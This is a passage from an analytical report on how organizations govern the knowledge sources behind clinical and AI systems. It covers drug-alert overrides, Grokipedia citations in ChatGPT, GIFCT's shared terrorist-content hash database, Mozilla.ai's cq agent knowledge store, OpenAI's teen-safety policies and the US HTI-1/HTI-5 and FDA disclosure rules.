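Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the rates before and after the update, and *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of questions. The range for blood pressure is 2.5 to 11.5 points, so the rise is probably real. For everything else it is −1.3 to 2.1 points, which is compatible with no change. The second row helps rule out other causes, such as a new model or a busy season, which would probably have raised referrals on other topics too. A hospital that looked only at the total would have seen a rise from 7.5% to 9.6% and might have ignored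 it.

The table groups questions by topic because an update can also change which questions bring up a source. Someone has to read a sample of the answers, because the table doesn't show whether the extra referrals are a mistake. The new guideline may have a lower referral threshold than the local rule, or it may reflect evidence that the hospital wants to follow.

If the system declines questions when its search finds nothing, a rise in refusals may mean that local documents have dropped out of the collection. A fall may mean that the system now uses outside passages to answer questions it used to decline.

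Small departments can't rely on these rates. If a department gets 50 blood pressure questions a month and referrals rise from 6 to 10, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the referral rate is about −6 to 22 percentage points, so the department can't tell whether the underlying rate rose or fell.

### What a high override rate means

The longest experience with overrides comes from drug alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, the earliest with data from 2000. Clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts.

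A high override rate may mean that the alert's threshold is wrong for the hospital, that users are tired of alerts and dismiss them unread, or that users read each alert and correctly judge that it doesn't apply to the patient. To tell these apart, the study teams agreed on criteria for an acceptable reason for an override, such as a plan to monitor the patient. Reviewers then checked the prescriber's reason against the patient's chart and published guidelines. The reviewers agreed closely, with kappa scores of 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement.

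The share of overrides judged appropriate depended heavily on the kind of alert. In every study that scored allergy alerts separately, the share was at least 83%. For drug interaction alerts, it ranged from 0% to 84% in individual studies, although the review's abstract gives 95% as the upper end. Five studies looked for harm, and the review lists all five as finding more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides.

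This method has a weakness when the guidelines are in dispute. A reviewer in Lille who used the American stroke guideline as the standard could mark a correct override of American advice as inappropriate, so reviewers should judge overrides by the local rule.

Reviewing overridden alerts can provide much more information than the override rate alone. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) covers two years of alerts at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium. The software produced 38,409 "very severe" interaction alerts, and prescribers overrode 88.2% of them, each time typing a reason and confirming it with a password. Pharmacists reviewed 14,320 of the overrides and recommended a change in only 453 (3.2%).

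About half of the alerts concerned two blood thinners. The software looked for interacting drugs within a week before and after each prescription, so it raised an alert even when a doctor was replacing one blood thinner with the other. The threshold was badly set, and a shorter window for that pair would fix it. Another third concerned pairs of drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. Prescribers often replied that the patient's heart tracing was normal or that they were monitoring it, which looks more like case-by-case judgement. The software could avoid many of those alerts by checking the tracing first.

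Some overrides were mistakes. Pharmacists found 88 cases in which a patient really was on two blood thinners at once, and the doctors accepted the pharmacists' advice every time. These doctors had probably seen so many false alarms about blood thinners that they dismissed a real one out of habit.

The override rate could not have identified the alerts that mattered. Prescribers overrode 92.4% of alerts about one group of blood thinners, and the same share of alerts about drugs that speed up the breakdown of another drug. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in 1.1% of those for the blood thinners and 17.8% of those for the other group. The second figure is based on only 107 reviews, but the gap is large. A hospital that switched off every alert with an override rate above 90% would have lost both groups of alerts.

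Users' opinions are not a reliable guide to which alerts to remove either. When Van De Sijpe and colleagues surveyed the hospital's doctors, 56 named the blood thinner alert the least useful and 53 named it the most useful. Only about one doctor in ten replied to the survey.

Clinicians in different workplaces can also judge the same alert differently. For *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* (2024), Biady, Lee and colleagues showed 20 Australian clinicians the same 20 alerts from one commercial database. General practitioners were the most likely to call them relevant, and hospital doctors the least. Hospital staff explained that they prescribe some of these combinations routinely and can monitor patients closely. One hospital pharmacist suggested that seeing "Major" on every alert made each one seem less important. The study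 included only four general practitioners and four hospital doctors, so it is better evidence of clinicians' reasons than of how common those reasons are. It suggests that a deployer should group overrides by department as well as by source.

Commercial databases differ so much in how they rate severity that many hospitals might want to edit what they buy. Leuven already edits its database, which derives from a German one with eight grades. A group of physicians and pharmacists sorts the interactions in the top three grades into the hospital's own categories. The 88.2% override rate was recorded after that work, but the study did not compare Leuven's categories with the original grades, so its results don't establish whether the editing helped. Van De Sijpe and colleagues cite studies in which adding details about the patient and the setting greatly reduced the number of alerts, but having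 fewer alerts does not necessarily reduce injuries. A hospital that edits its alerts should count adverse drug events as well as overrides, before and after the change.

### Grokipedia, a source that nobody chose

Leuven chose its database, but an organization whose assistant searches the open web can end up relying on a source that nobody there selected or knows about. Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia. xAI's language model, Grok, writes or adapts the articles.

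Wikipedia and Grokipedia have different norms for what counts as a good source. Wikipedia's volunteers prefer secondary sources such as newspapers and publish ratings of 880 frequently discussed websites. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected almost all of Grokipedia's articles in its first week and checked their citations against those ratings.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
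|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sites | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sites | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one "blacklisted" site | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Grokipedia cited Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum, 42 times and the conspiracy website InfoWars 34 times, while the matching Wikipedia articles cited neither. Wikipedia's own ratings naturally favour Wikipedia, but a separate set of ratings based on outside experts also favoured it. Grokipedia's articles also cite about twice as many sources, so each has more chances to include a bad one. Triedman is a part-time contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, though he did this work independently. PolitiFact found that Grokipedia's additions to text taken from Wikipedia often lacked supporting citations or were misleading or opinionated.

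In January 2026 the *Guardian* tested whether ChatGPT used Grokipedia as a source. According to Dataconomy, GPT-5.2 cited it nine times in its answers to more than a dozen questions, mostly on obscure subjects. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* mentions the Iranian government's links to a telecommunications company, and a historian who testified in a Holocaust denier's libel case. ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia on the January 6 insurrection, HIV/AIDS or media bias against Donald Trump. A deployer that spot-checked only famous topics would therefore have missed the problem. Grokipedia may have appeared on obscure subjects because fewer good pages cover them.

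OpenAI replied that the model searches a "broad range of publicly available sources and viewpoints" and that filters reduce the risk of showing links associated with severe harm. These filters might not exclude an encyclopedia with looser sourcing standards, because most of its pages are harmless.

Assistants cite Grokipedia far less than Wikipedia. Law (2026), in *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia and 24.9 million of Wikipedia across several AI products by March 2026. The data come from Ahrefs, the search-marketing firm where Law works. In another Ahrefs count, Grokipedia appeared in about 263,000 of ChatGPT's answers to 13.6 million prompts, or roughly 2%, while Wikipedia appeared in about 21%. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* quotes these figures from The Verge. The shares depend on which prompts Ahrefs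 chose.

The current figure could be quite different. Stan Ventures, a marketing agency, reports that Grokipedia's traffic from search engines fell by more than 80% between February and April 2026. Counting citations is also difficult. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds*, describes a test in which OpenAI's programming interface cited the same websites as ChatGPT more often than it cited the same pages. Searchable reports that the number of pages ChatGPT listed as consulted rose overnight in August 2026, from 11.6 to 22.5 per answer. It is unclear whether ChatGPT had started to read more pages or only to disclose more of them.

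Grokipedia then stopped changing. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, noticed that readers' corrections had been waiting for weeks, although the site used to decide on most corrections within minutes. They suggested a simple, well-documented update, that SpaceX had gone public in June, and nothing happened. Across 34,519 pages with suggested edits, they found no decisions from the previous three months and 13,002 suggestions still waiting. None of the roughly 480 articles with archived copies from both before and after 24 April had changed.

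The site's public log of edits was unreliable too. After a mass rewrite in March, the log listed many previously approved edits as rejected, though some of those changes were still in the articles. Updates resumed in late September, according to *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026). Adair, a journalism professor, found 32 errors in the article about him. Another article merged his life with that of a baseball player of the same name.

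A monitoring system that reacts only to updates would have missed the five-month freeze, when there were none. Staff should record how often each source normally changes and investigate when it goes unchanged for much longer than usual.

### Controlling what changes

The sources a web-searching assistant cites can change even when every page stays the same. *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)* (Ong, 2025), a ranking that Ahrefs updates monthly, reports that citations of Reddit fell by 32% in a month while those of Walmart rose by 55%. *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reports that government health, research and regulators' sites rose in the October ranking. This may be an improvement for users in the United States, whose queries the data cover, but if the same shift sent a French user to the US drug regulator more often,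 it would make a mismatch more likely.

A deployer can gain some control by limiting the assistant's searches to a list of allowed websites. If Grokipedia isn't on the list, the assistant can't search it directly, though an allowed site might still repeat its claims. With this restriction, searches will find nothing on some obscure questions.

An allowed website can still change overnight. The deployer can keep fixed versions of its most important rules, approved copies that stay the same until someone approves a replacement. In the stricter of *ContextNest*'s two modes, agents can't use a new document until someone other than its author approves it. Each approval creates a checkpoint, a numbered list of the versions in force at that moment, so staff can later reconstruct the collection as it stood on a given day. The software also computes a fingerprint for each version from its text, author,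 date and the previous version's fingerprint. If someone quietly rewrites an old entry, as happened in Grokipedia's log, the fingerprints no longer match.

Unlike live pages, fixed versions go out of date unless someone replaces them, so every copy needs a review date and a person responsible for it.

The evidence that such controls improve answers is thin. Sulpovar and colleagues ran 30 queries on a collection that contained both outdated and current versions of documents. Selecting only approved documents gave 97% acceptable answers, compared with 90% to 93% for keyword search, a difference of one or two questions. It also used about a third as much input text. PromptOwl, the first author's company, develops the software. The stronger reason to use these controls is that they make errors traceable.

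Before approving an update, staff should load it into a copy of the system, re-run the divergent cases and check which answers changed. A web-searching assistant's sources change without warning, so staff should run its cases on a schedule, perhaps weekly. They should use the same product their colleagues use, because OpenAI's API and ChatGPT don't always cite the same pages.

*ContextNest* also specifies an audit record that logs the address, version, author, last edit, time of access and checkpoint for every document an agent opens. It has no separate field for the issuing body or jurisdiction, so a deployer worried about imported norms would have to add them. The system can keep a copy of material the agent fetches live from outside, but by default it deletes the copy after 30 days unless someone approves or pins it. A hospital that expects to investigate complaints months later needs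 to keep copies longer. The record also can't protect against a reviewer who approves the wrong guideline.

If staff discover that an update brought in the wrong threshold, they can restore the previous version within minutes. They can then search the records for every answer that used the faulty version and contact the clinicians who received those answers. Some of their patients may still be taking a drug that the local rule would not have recommended.

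## Running a knowledge base that many organizations share

The hospital in Lille can restore its own copy of a guideline within minutes. But if the wrong threshold came from a shared collection, every other hospital that uses the collection still has the error, and only the maintainer can correct it for all of them. The maintainer also decides who may add entries, what each entry must include about its scope, how people can contest an entry, and how an organization can keep its own exception. Maintainers have made very different choices for a database of terrorist content, a store of lessons for programming agents, and a set of safety policies for products that teenagers use.

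### Fingerprints of terrorist content

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is a non-profit organization whose members are technology companies. Its database helps online platforms recognise terrorist images, videos and documents that other platforms have already found. The companies share hashes instead of the files. A hash is a number that software calculates from a file's contents. The same software always produces the same number from the same file, but nobody can rebuild the file from that number.

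GIFCT uses two kinds of hash. A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies, so changing a single pixel prevents a match. A perceptual hash also finds near-copies because, as GIFCT's *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* (2023) explains, files that look alike produce hashes that are mathematically close. Software can measure closeness by counting the positions at which two hashes differ. For example, 10110010 and 10110011 differ at one position (real hashes are much longer). Somebody has to decide how many differences still count as a match. A higher limit catches more re-edited copies of an attack video, but also more harmless files.

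Either kind of hash identifies the file but not why someone posted it. A recruiter and a human rights researcher who upload the same clip produce the same hash.

Only GIFCT and members that have signed an information-sharing agreement can use the database, and each new entry has to fit published inclusion criteria. At first the criteria covered only images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. In 2019 GIFCT added footage that attackers stream or record, and after a review in 2021 it added attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda. GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) explains that people who write manifestos rarely belong to a known terrorist organization, so a list of organizations would miss them.

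GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*, published in May 2026, counts about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025. They represent about 408,000 distinct items, because one video can circulate in many altered versions. About 13% of the hashes have a label that links them to a particular attack. About 92% have a label for the type of behaviour:

| Behavioural label | Share of hashes with such a label |
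|---|---|
| Glorification of terrorist acts | 75.62% |
| Graphic violence from an attack | 16.02% |
| Recruitment and instruction | 6.29% |
| Imminent credible threats | 2.07% |

These are a kind of scope label, but they describe the content rather than the places or communities whose rules it breaks. The largest category also depends on a value judgment. Companies could disagree about whether a song mourning a dead fighter glorifies terrorism, and a moderator who sees only the label can't tell what the contributor counted as glorification. GIFCT acknowledges that its members define terrorism slightly differently, but says the criteria cover severe content on which they broadly agree.

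Seven companies joined in 2025, a record, including Anthropic, TikTok, Roblox and GitHub. X, one of the four founders, left to concentrate on its own safety work. These changes brought membership to 39, and GIFCT (2026) puts it at 44 in November 2026. GIFCT's *Membership* page now also lists Bluesky and Spotify. A company can join without using the database. The annual report names 23 companies and services that have connected to it or are doing so. Most of them host what users post, and Anthropic is not among them.

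A member that disagrees with an entry can record this in the database, where other participating members can see it. By the end of 2025, about 2% of hashes had any feedback, nearly all of it positive. The entries may be good, or members may seldom check each other's work. The feedback isn't enough to tell which, because members presumably comment on entries they come across rather than on a random sample.

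Researchers from START, an American consortium that studies terrorism, reviewed the database with member companies and experts from six government and civil society organizations. In February 2025, GIFCT (2025) announced START's recommendations to make the database more transparent and accurate, and promised to implement them during the year. GIFCT's annual report for 2024 (GIFCT, 2025) also describes work on barriers that discourage members from giving feedback, in line with the review's findings. The share of hashes with feedback in that report was also about 2%, so a year of work made no visible difference on this measure. The next report's pages on the database do not list which recommendations GIFCT has carried out.

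Companies can withdraw hashes they submitted, for instance after another member objects. They may also withdraw a hash because they no longer have the file, since privacy law limits how long they can keep it. If they leave the hash in place after the file is gone, it is very hard to check, because GIFCT does not store the original files and a reviewer would have to wait for another copy to appear on some platform.

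### One company's judgment on many platforms

On 21 October 2026, GIFCT activated its emergency procedure after an extremist attack in Kuching, Malaysia. According to GIFCT's *Perpetrator Content Incident Activated in Response to Violent Extremist Event in Kuching* (2026), members added about 826 visually distinct items to the database over the next 31 hours. Each company reviewed posts, including copies shared in different contexts, under its own terms of service. One platform could therefore leave up a news report that another removed, although both had recognised the footage from the same hash.

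Few people would want every platform to find such footage on its own. Tech Policy Press' *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate* credits GIFCT's emergency procedures with limiting the spread of live streams and manifestos that can traumatise viewers and inspire further attacks.

The legal scholar evelyn douek is more worried about what happens outside emergencies. In *The Rise of Content Cartels*, Douek (2020) uses "content cartels" to mean platforms that jointly remove content or people without adequate oversight. Platforms first shared hashes of child sexual abuse images, where the harm is extreme and almost everyone agrees on the definition. In 2016, executives hesitated to do the same for terrorism because its definition is contested and some governments call their opponents terrorists. Under pressure from European legislators, the platforms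 announced a shared database later that year. Douek expects the same model to spread to influence campaigns, faked videos and hate speech, where people agree even less about what to remove.

Even a well-defined list can cause damage well beyond its purpose. In 2008, the Internet Watch Foundation mistakenly added the cover of an album by the rock band Scorpions to its British list of child abuse images. Internet providers then blocked the band's Wikipedia article, and most people in the UK could not edit any part of Wikipedia.

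Douek thinks platforms should keep cooperating, because some harms move from one platform to another and a platform acting alone can't do much about them. But she calls for outside oversight and a way to correct mistakes. In later slides, she also criticises the unclear definition of "glorification", the label on 72% of the database at the time and a similar share today.

The choice of inclusion criteria also involves a trade-off. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reports a UN expert's concern that governments often put groups on sanctions lists for political reasons. It adds that several UN lists target Islamist groups, so mistaken removals will mostly affect Muslim and Middle Eastern communities. GIFCT presents its broader criteria partly as a response to this bias. But a broader definition based on behaviour gives more weight to the judgment of the companies that add entries.

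In response to the charge that it spreads one company's judgment, GIFCT says that each member decides under its own policy how to use a hash, and that adding one doesn't automatically remove content from other platforms. The official diagram shows a second platform sending a match to a human reviewer before acting. If members work that way, Douek's objection is much weaker.

However, the annual report gives no figure for how often members act on a match without review. The closest evidence concerns hash systems in general. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance that works on free expression and privacy in the technology industry, summarises one of its discussions in *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025). The summary describes many such systems as highly or partly automated, with little room for human review, and notes that small platforms have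 less capacity to check shared signals.

The missing figure matters a great deal. If *u* is the share of matches that platforms act on without review, and *e* is the chance that a reviewer accepts a wrong entry, the share of platforms that repeat the mistake is:

$$u+(1-u)\,e$$

Suppose one company wrongly adds a video to the shared database, and the video appears on 20 other platforms whose reviewers would accept the entry 30% of the time. If the platforms remove 80% of matches without review, about 17 of the 20 will remove the video. If they remove only 10% without review, about 7 will. The rules are the same in both cases, so GIFCT's principle that platforms decide independently isn't enough to determine how much one company's judgment affects the others.

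### Lessons that programming agents share

Entries in GIFCT's database come from companies that have applied to join. Mozilla.ai, an AI company founded by the organization behind the Firefox browser, has designed a knowledge store called cq that AI agents contribute to directly. *Architecture*, Mozilla.ai's technical description of cq, gives the example of Stripe, a payments service that refuses requests when software sends too many but returns the code that normally means success. An agent that doesn't know this may write a program that treats failed requests as successful.

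An entry about this problem would move through the system in four steps:

1. The agent proposes the lesson. Software checks it for personal data, hidden instructions and poor quality, then stores it on the developer's own machine with a confidence score of 0.5.
2. A human reviewer approves it for the store that the whole organization shares.
3. Other agents in the organization confirm that the lesson is right, which raises its score, or flag it as wrong or outdated.
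4. Reviewers remove anything specific to the company and approve the entry for a global store that anyone can read.

Individual developers could skip the organization's store and nominate a lesson directly for the global store. Mozilla.ai's working prototype has the local and organization tiers, but the global tier is only planned. The sample entry in *Architecture*, with 847 confirmations from 312 organizations and a score of 0.94, therefore illustrates the format and does not record real use.

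The designers know that a raw count of confirmations can mislead. In their plan, three agents from three independent organizations count for more than 800 agents from two. A standard formula from survey statistics helps to test this rule, by estimating how many independent opinions a group of similar ones is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of confirmations, *m* is the number from each organization, and *ρ* measures how closely agents in one organization agree, from 0 (no more than unrelated agents would) to 1 (always). If 400 agents in each of two organizations always agree, their 800 confirmations are worth two independent ones. If *ρ* is 0.5, they are worth about four, which is more than the three confirmations from agents in separate organizations. The rule is right only if *ρ* is above about 0.67. A value that high is plausible when a company's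 agents all run the same model on the same code.

But the formula treats all the organizations as one kind. Suppose the global store has 300 start-ups and 12 banks as members, and an entry advises agents to retry failed payments automatically. Agents at 270 start-ups confirm it. The banks require a person to approve a repeated payment, so the advice is wrong for all of them. An agent at a bank would see that 87% of organizations had confirmed the entry, even though confirmations from start-ups are almost no evidence that the advice suits a bank. A rule that rewards independent confirmations would make the entry look even stronger, because each of the 270 start-ups is a separate organization.

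The banks' own agents might confirm the entry too, because an agent learns that a lesson is wrong when a program fails, and a program that breaks an internal approval rule can run perfectly. Confirmation by use works well for facts, such as the code Stripe returns, but much less well for norms. cq stores both in the same format. It classes entries as pitfalls, workarounds or tool recommendations, and whether to recommend a tool depends on what an organization thinks of the tool's price, privacy and supplier. A score of 0.94 therefore means something different for a recommendation than for a fact about Stripe.

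The planned global tier could make mismatches harder to see. The sample entry records the programming language, framework and technical environment, but has no field for jurisdiction or industry. Reviewers are also supposed to remove company details before an entry goes global, which protects confidential information but may also remove the only clue that the advice came from a start-up. Reviewers could replace the company's name with a general description, such as "online retailer, European Union, no regulated payments".

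cq's rule for deleting unused entries could also work against small groups. It deletes entries that nobody has looked up or confirmed within a set period, but keeps a record of where they came from. A lesson that matters only to the 12 banks will get fewer lookups than one that matters to 300 start-ups, even if every bank needs it. The period should therefore depend on how many members an entry could apply to.

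cq does handle disagreement better than many collections. An entry can state that it contradicts or replaces another, and the design calls for a warning when an agent retrieves one that is disputed or close to going out of date. The warning would be more useful to a bank if it also named the kinds of organization that had objected.

### Policies to copy and edit

A maintainer can avoid some of these problems by giving each organization its own copy of the rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, is a free model that checks whether content breaks a written policy. A developer puts both the policy and the content into the prompt, and can change a rule by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

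The model still needs a good policy, and OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) notes that even experienced teams struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules. In March 2026, OpenAI therefore released a pack of six ready-made policies through an online community run by ROOST, a non-profit that provides free safety tools. They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, which both work on children's use of technology, advised on the policies.

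OpenAI calls the pack a starting point and encourages developers to adapt, translate and extend it. Translation alone is not enough. For example, if the policy on age-restricted goods used the American age limit for alcohol, an accurate French translation would still block lawful sales. Policies on body ideals and roleplay require harder judgments, because parents in one country may object to something that parents in another consider ordinary.

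It is unclear whether developers make such changes. OpenAI's announcement has no figures on how many use the policies or edit them. The only addition it mentions is a policy on exclusivity and overreliance from everyone.ai, which helped with the original pack. Tunisia's panel kept most of Singapore's autism guideline unchanged, even after specialists examined each statement. A small company may change even less. The developers who most need a ready-made policy are those who found it hard to write their own, so they may not know which sentences to question.

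The maintainer could mark the sentences most likely to need local changes. An age limit could be a blank that the developer has to fill in before the policy will run. For value judgments, the maintainer could include a few borderline examples in the pack, with the intended answers, and ask the developer to agree or disagree with each. That would take perhaps an hour, and the developer would be deciding on those judgments instead of inheriting them by accident. Developers would still need test cases where the original and edited policies give different answers, to check that the model follows their edits.

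### Comparing the three

| | GIFCT's hash database | cq | Teen-safety policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope labels | Type of content, and the group or attack behind it | Programming language, framework and environment | Subject and age group |
| Contesting an entry | Members record disagreement; users appeal to the platform that removed their post | Agents flag an entry | Developers edit their copy or suggest changes in public |
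| Leaving | Members can resign, as X did | Organizations can keep to their own tiers | Developers keep their copy |
| Who is represented | Companies on the board; officials and civil society as advisers | Reviewers inside each organization; community governance planned | Two expert organizations consulted |

None of the descriptions mentions a label for jurisdiction, which is the label that a deployer worried about imported norms needs most.

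Leaving is easiest with a policy pack, but an organization that keeps its own copy stops receiving the maintainer's corrections. A platform that leaves GIFCT loses quick warnings about new attack videos. The right to leave protects small members least, because they probably can't manage without these warnings, while a large company may be able to.

The people whose posts, purchases or conversations these systems screen have little say in any of the three. GIFCT comes closest to including them. Its rules require members to accept appeals from users, and in 2025 it had a committee of 18 experts from governments and civil society, but the committee only advises. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube have permanent seats on the board, which provides the operating budget, and members elected Discord and Twitch to two more seats for 2026. GIFCT is now adding another elected seat and reorganising its advisory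 body. The elected seats give smaller companies more influence but do not represent users.

### What a charter should contain

A maintainer can write its answers to these problems into a charter that every member accepts on joining. A sound one would contain at least these rules:

1. Every entry has a complete scope label, including jurisdiction, and states whether it records a fact or a norm. Someone from a different kind of organization approves any entry that depends on a value judgment.
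2. An entry expires when its contributor deletes the evidence for it, unless another member can confirm it.
3. Members publish how often they act on entries without human review.
4. Anyone affected by a decision can appeal to the organization that made it. If the appeal reveals a faulty entry, that organization tells the maintainer, who marks the entry as disputed, rules on it by a fixed date and informs every member that used it.
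5. Each member keeps its exceptions in a separate layer that updates can't overwrite, with a reason and a review date for each.
6. Adding a new category of content requires public notice and a vote.
7. Small members and people affected by the decisions have votes on the governing board.
8. A member that leaves can take its own entries and exceptions with it.

The fourth rule closes a gap in GIFCT's published arrangements. A user who wins an appeal gets the post back on one platform, but the hash may still cause removals on others. The deadline matters too, because readers' corrections to Grokipedia waited months without a decision. The Global Network Initiative's summary also calls for ways to challenge wrongful removals and revise shared signals.

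Software already makes the fifth rule practical for hashes. ROOST's *Hasher-Matcher-Actioner (HMA)* describes a moderation tool that checks uploads against both shared lists and the platform's own. A platform could keep its own list of files it has reviewed and decided to allow, and check that list first. Countries that adapt WHO's SMART Guidelines keep a similar log of their changes.

The maintainer can also use exceptions to find entries that need a narrower scope label, even if no organization complains. If 9 of 12 banks have made an exception to the entry on payments and none of the 300 start-ups has, the overall rate is under 3%, which looks like a minor problem. Counting by type of organization shows that most of the banks made an exception, so the entry's scope label should be narrower.

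Maintainers may have good reasons not to publish everything about a shared knowledge base. BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights, studied Lantern, a programme through which companies share signals about child sexual exploitation. BSR warned that publishing details could help offenders manipulate the system and could attract governments that want user data. It suggested publishing some information and showing the rest only to selected groups. Even if entries stay secret, a maintainer could provide some oversight by letting outside auditors inspect individual entries and publish their error rates.

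Audits also cost money. In 2025, GIFCT spent $215,588 on the database and incident response together, not counting members' own work. At one minute each, reviewing all 408,000 distinct items would take 6,800 hours, or about four years for one full-time employee. A random sample of 1,000 would take about 17 hours. If 20 were wrong, the 95% range for the error rate would be 1.3% to 3.1%, which is precise enough to show whether the database has a serious problem. GIFCT (2022) mentions the organization's first exercise in sampling and reviewing hashes. Contributors would have to supply the files, and auditors should count missing files separately so that they aren't counted as correct.

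A single random sample can still miss errors that mostly affect one group. If 2% of the items are in Urdu, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 of them, too few to measure an error rate. The auditors should therefore draw a separate sample for each major language and have speakers of that language review it.

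## What law and contracts require of suppliers and deployers

A charter binds only the organizations that accept it, and many hospitals buy an assistant from a vendor. The law and the purchase contract determine what such a hospital can find out about the assistant's sources and who pays if a borrowed norm harms a patient. One American rule came close to requiring vendors to disclose whose norms their software follows, but the government is about to withdraw it.

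### The American disclosure rule

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since 2012, ONC has required certified software to show where its guideline-based advice comes from. In January 2024, HHS finalized a rule known as HTI-1, which extended this duty to AI and expanded the "source attributes" that developers had to supply.

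HTI-1 covered evidence-based and predictive tools. Evidence-based tools apply fixed rules, often taken from consensus guidelines. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) gives the example of software that recommends a follow-up appointment within 12 weeks because the US Preventive Services Task Force advises it. Predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts, learn relationships from data. According to a legal analysis, Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data Technology and Interoperability Focuses on AI*, language models would likely count as predictive if a certified developer supplied them to support decisions.

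AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* lists 13 attributes for evidence-based tools and 31 for predictive ones. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) describes four of the 13 as older requirements: a citation, the developer, the funding source, and the release and revision dates. The other nine cover the tool's use of demographic, social and health-status data. The 31 for predictive tools include intended and out-of-scope uses, training data, validation and plans for maintenance. Under the regulation text in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), developers had to give "a limited set of identified users" access to plain-language descriptions, so most clinicians might never have seen them.

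In December 2025, HHS proposed removing both lists. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) gives several reasons. Developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. HHS had once estimated that better-informed choices of sepsis software could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it had found no evidence of such benefits. The duty also applied only to certified developers, while other companies could sell similar tools without meeting it.

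HHS added that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had ever opened an attribute. This is weak evidence that nobody did, because hospitals had used software with the new attributes for less than a year and HHS cites no study that counted how often anyone opened them. The report that clinicians ignored them came from the developers, who bore the cost of supplying them.

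HHS released the final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the requirement. Some commenters argued that the real readers of the descriptions were the hospital teams that buy software and check its safety, not bedside clinicians. In an earlier letter, the California Attorney General (2026) had compared the attributes to a nutrition label that shows a tool's intended use, target patients and known risks. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but removed the requirement. It reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the descriptions, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

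The rule appears to remove the short list too. Both lists are in paragraph (b)(11)(iv) of the regulation, and *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) includes that paragraph among those removed. But the article describes the change as applying to predictive tools, so a hospital that relies on the citations should check the amended regulation. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by the GAO, Congress's audit office, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, except for a few provisions that follow on 1 January 2027. The change to decision support takes effect on the earlier date, so the old duty applies until then.

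### How much the lists would have revealed

The short list could expose some mismatches. Suppose the software reminds doctors to offer women a mammogram every two years from age 40, as the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends. A hospital that follows the American Cancer Society, which recommends yearly mammograms from 45 to 54, could see from the citation that the reminder was based on another body's recommendation. Someone would still have to compare the two schedules, because no attribute recorded the hospital's own rule.

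The long list included more information about where a tool would fit. One attribute, much like a scope label, described how relevant the training data were to the setting where the hospital would use the tool. A buyer might have guessed from it that a model would default to American practice. But the attributes described the tool as a whole, and none required an inventory of the documents that an assistant searches or an order of precedence for sources that disagree.

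The duty also applied only to tools that a developer supplied as part of a certified product, according to ONC's *Decision support interventions*. It would not have covered a reference tool that clinicians opened separately in a browser, even if they used it for every patient. The repeal removes a modest source of information about imported norms, and it matters most to hospitals whose record software includes many built-in reminders.

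### What the FDA asks developers to show

ONC's argument that safety belongs to the FDA leaves a gap, because Congress has exempted much decision-support software from the FDA's device rules. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets four conditions for the exemption:

1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, which can include clinical guidelines.
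3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. For the fourth, the agency recommends that developers describe the intended users and patients, the method behind the recommendations and the supporting evidence. The description should let clinicians judge whether the data represent their patients. A vendor that wants to avoid device regulation therefore still has a reason to name its sources after HTI-5 takes effect.

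This helps a clinician who wants to know where a recommendation came from. But the description, like a citation, does not have to mention the rules that the software left out.

The FDA considers clinicians who have to make an urgent decision unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning. An assistant intended to recommend the first scan in a suspected stroke would therefore probably count as a medical device, however well it cited its sources.

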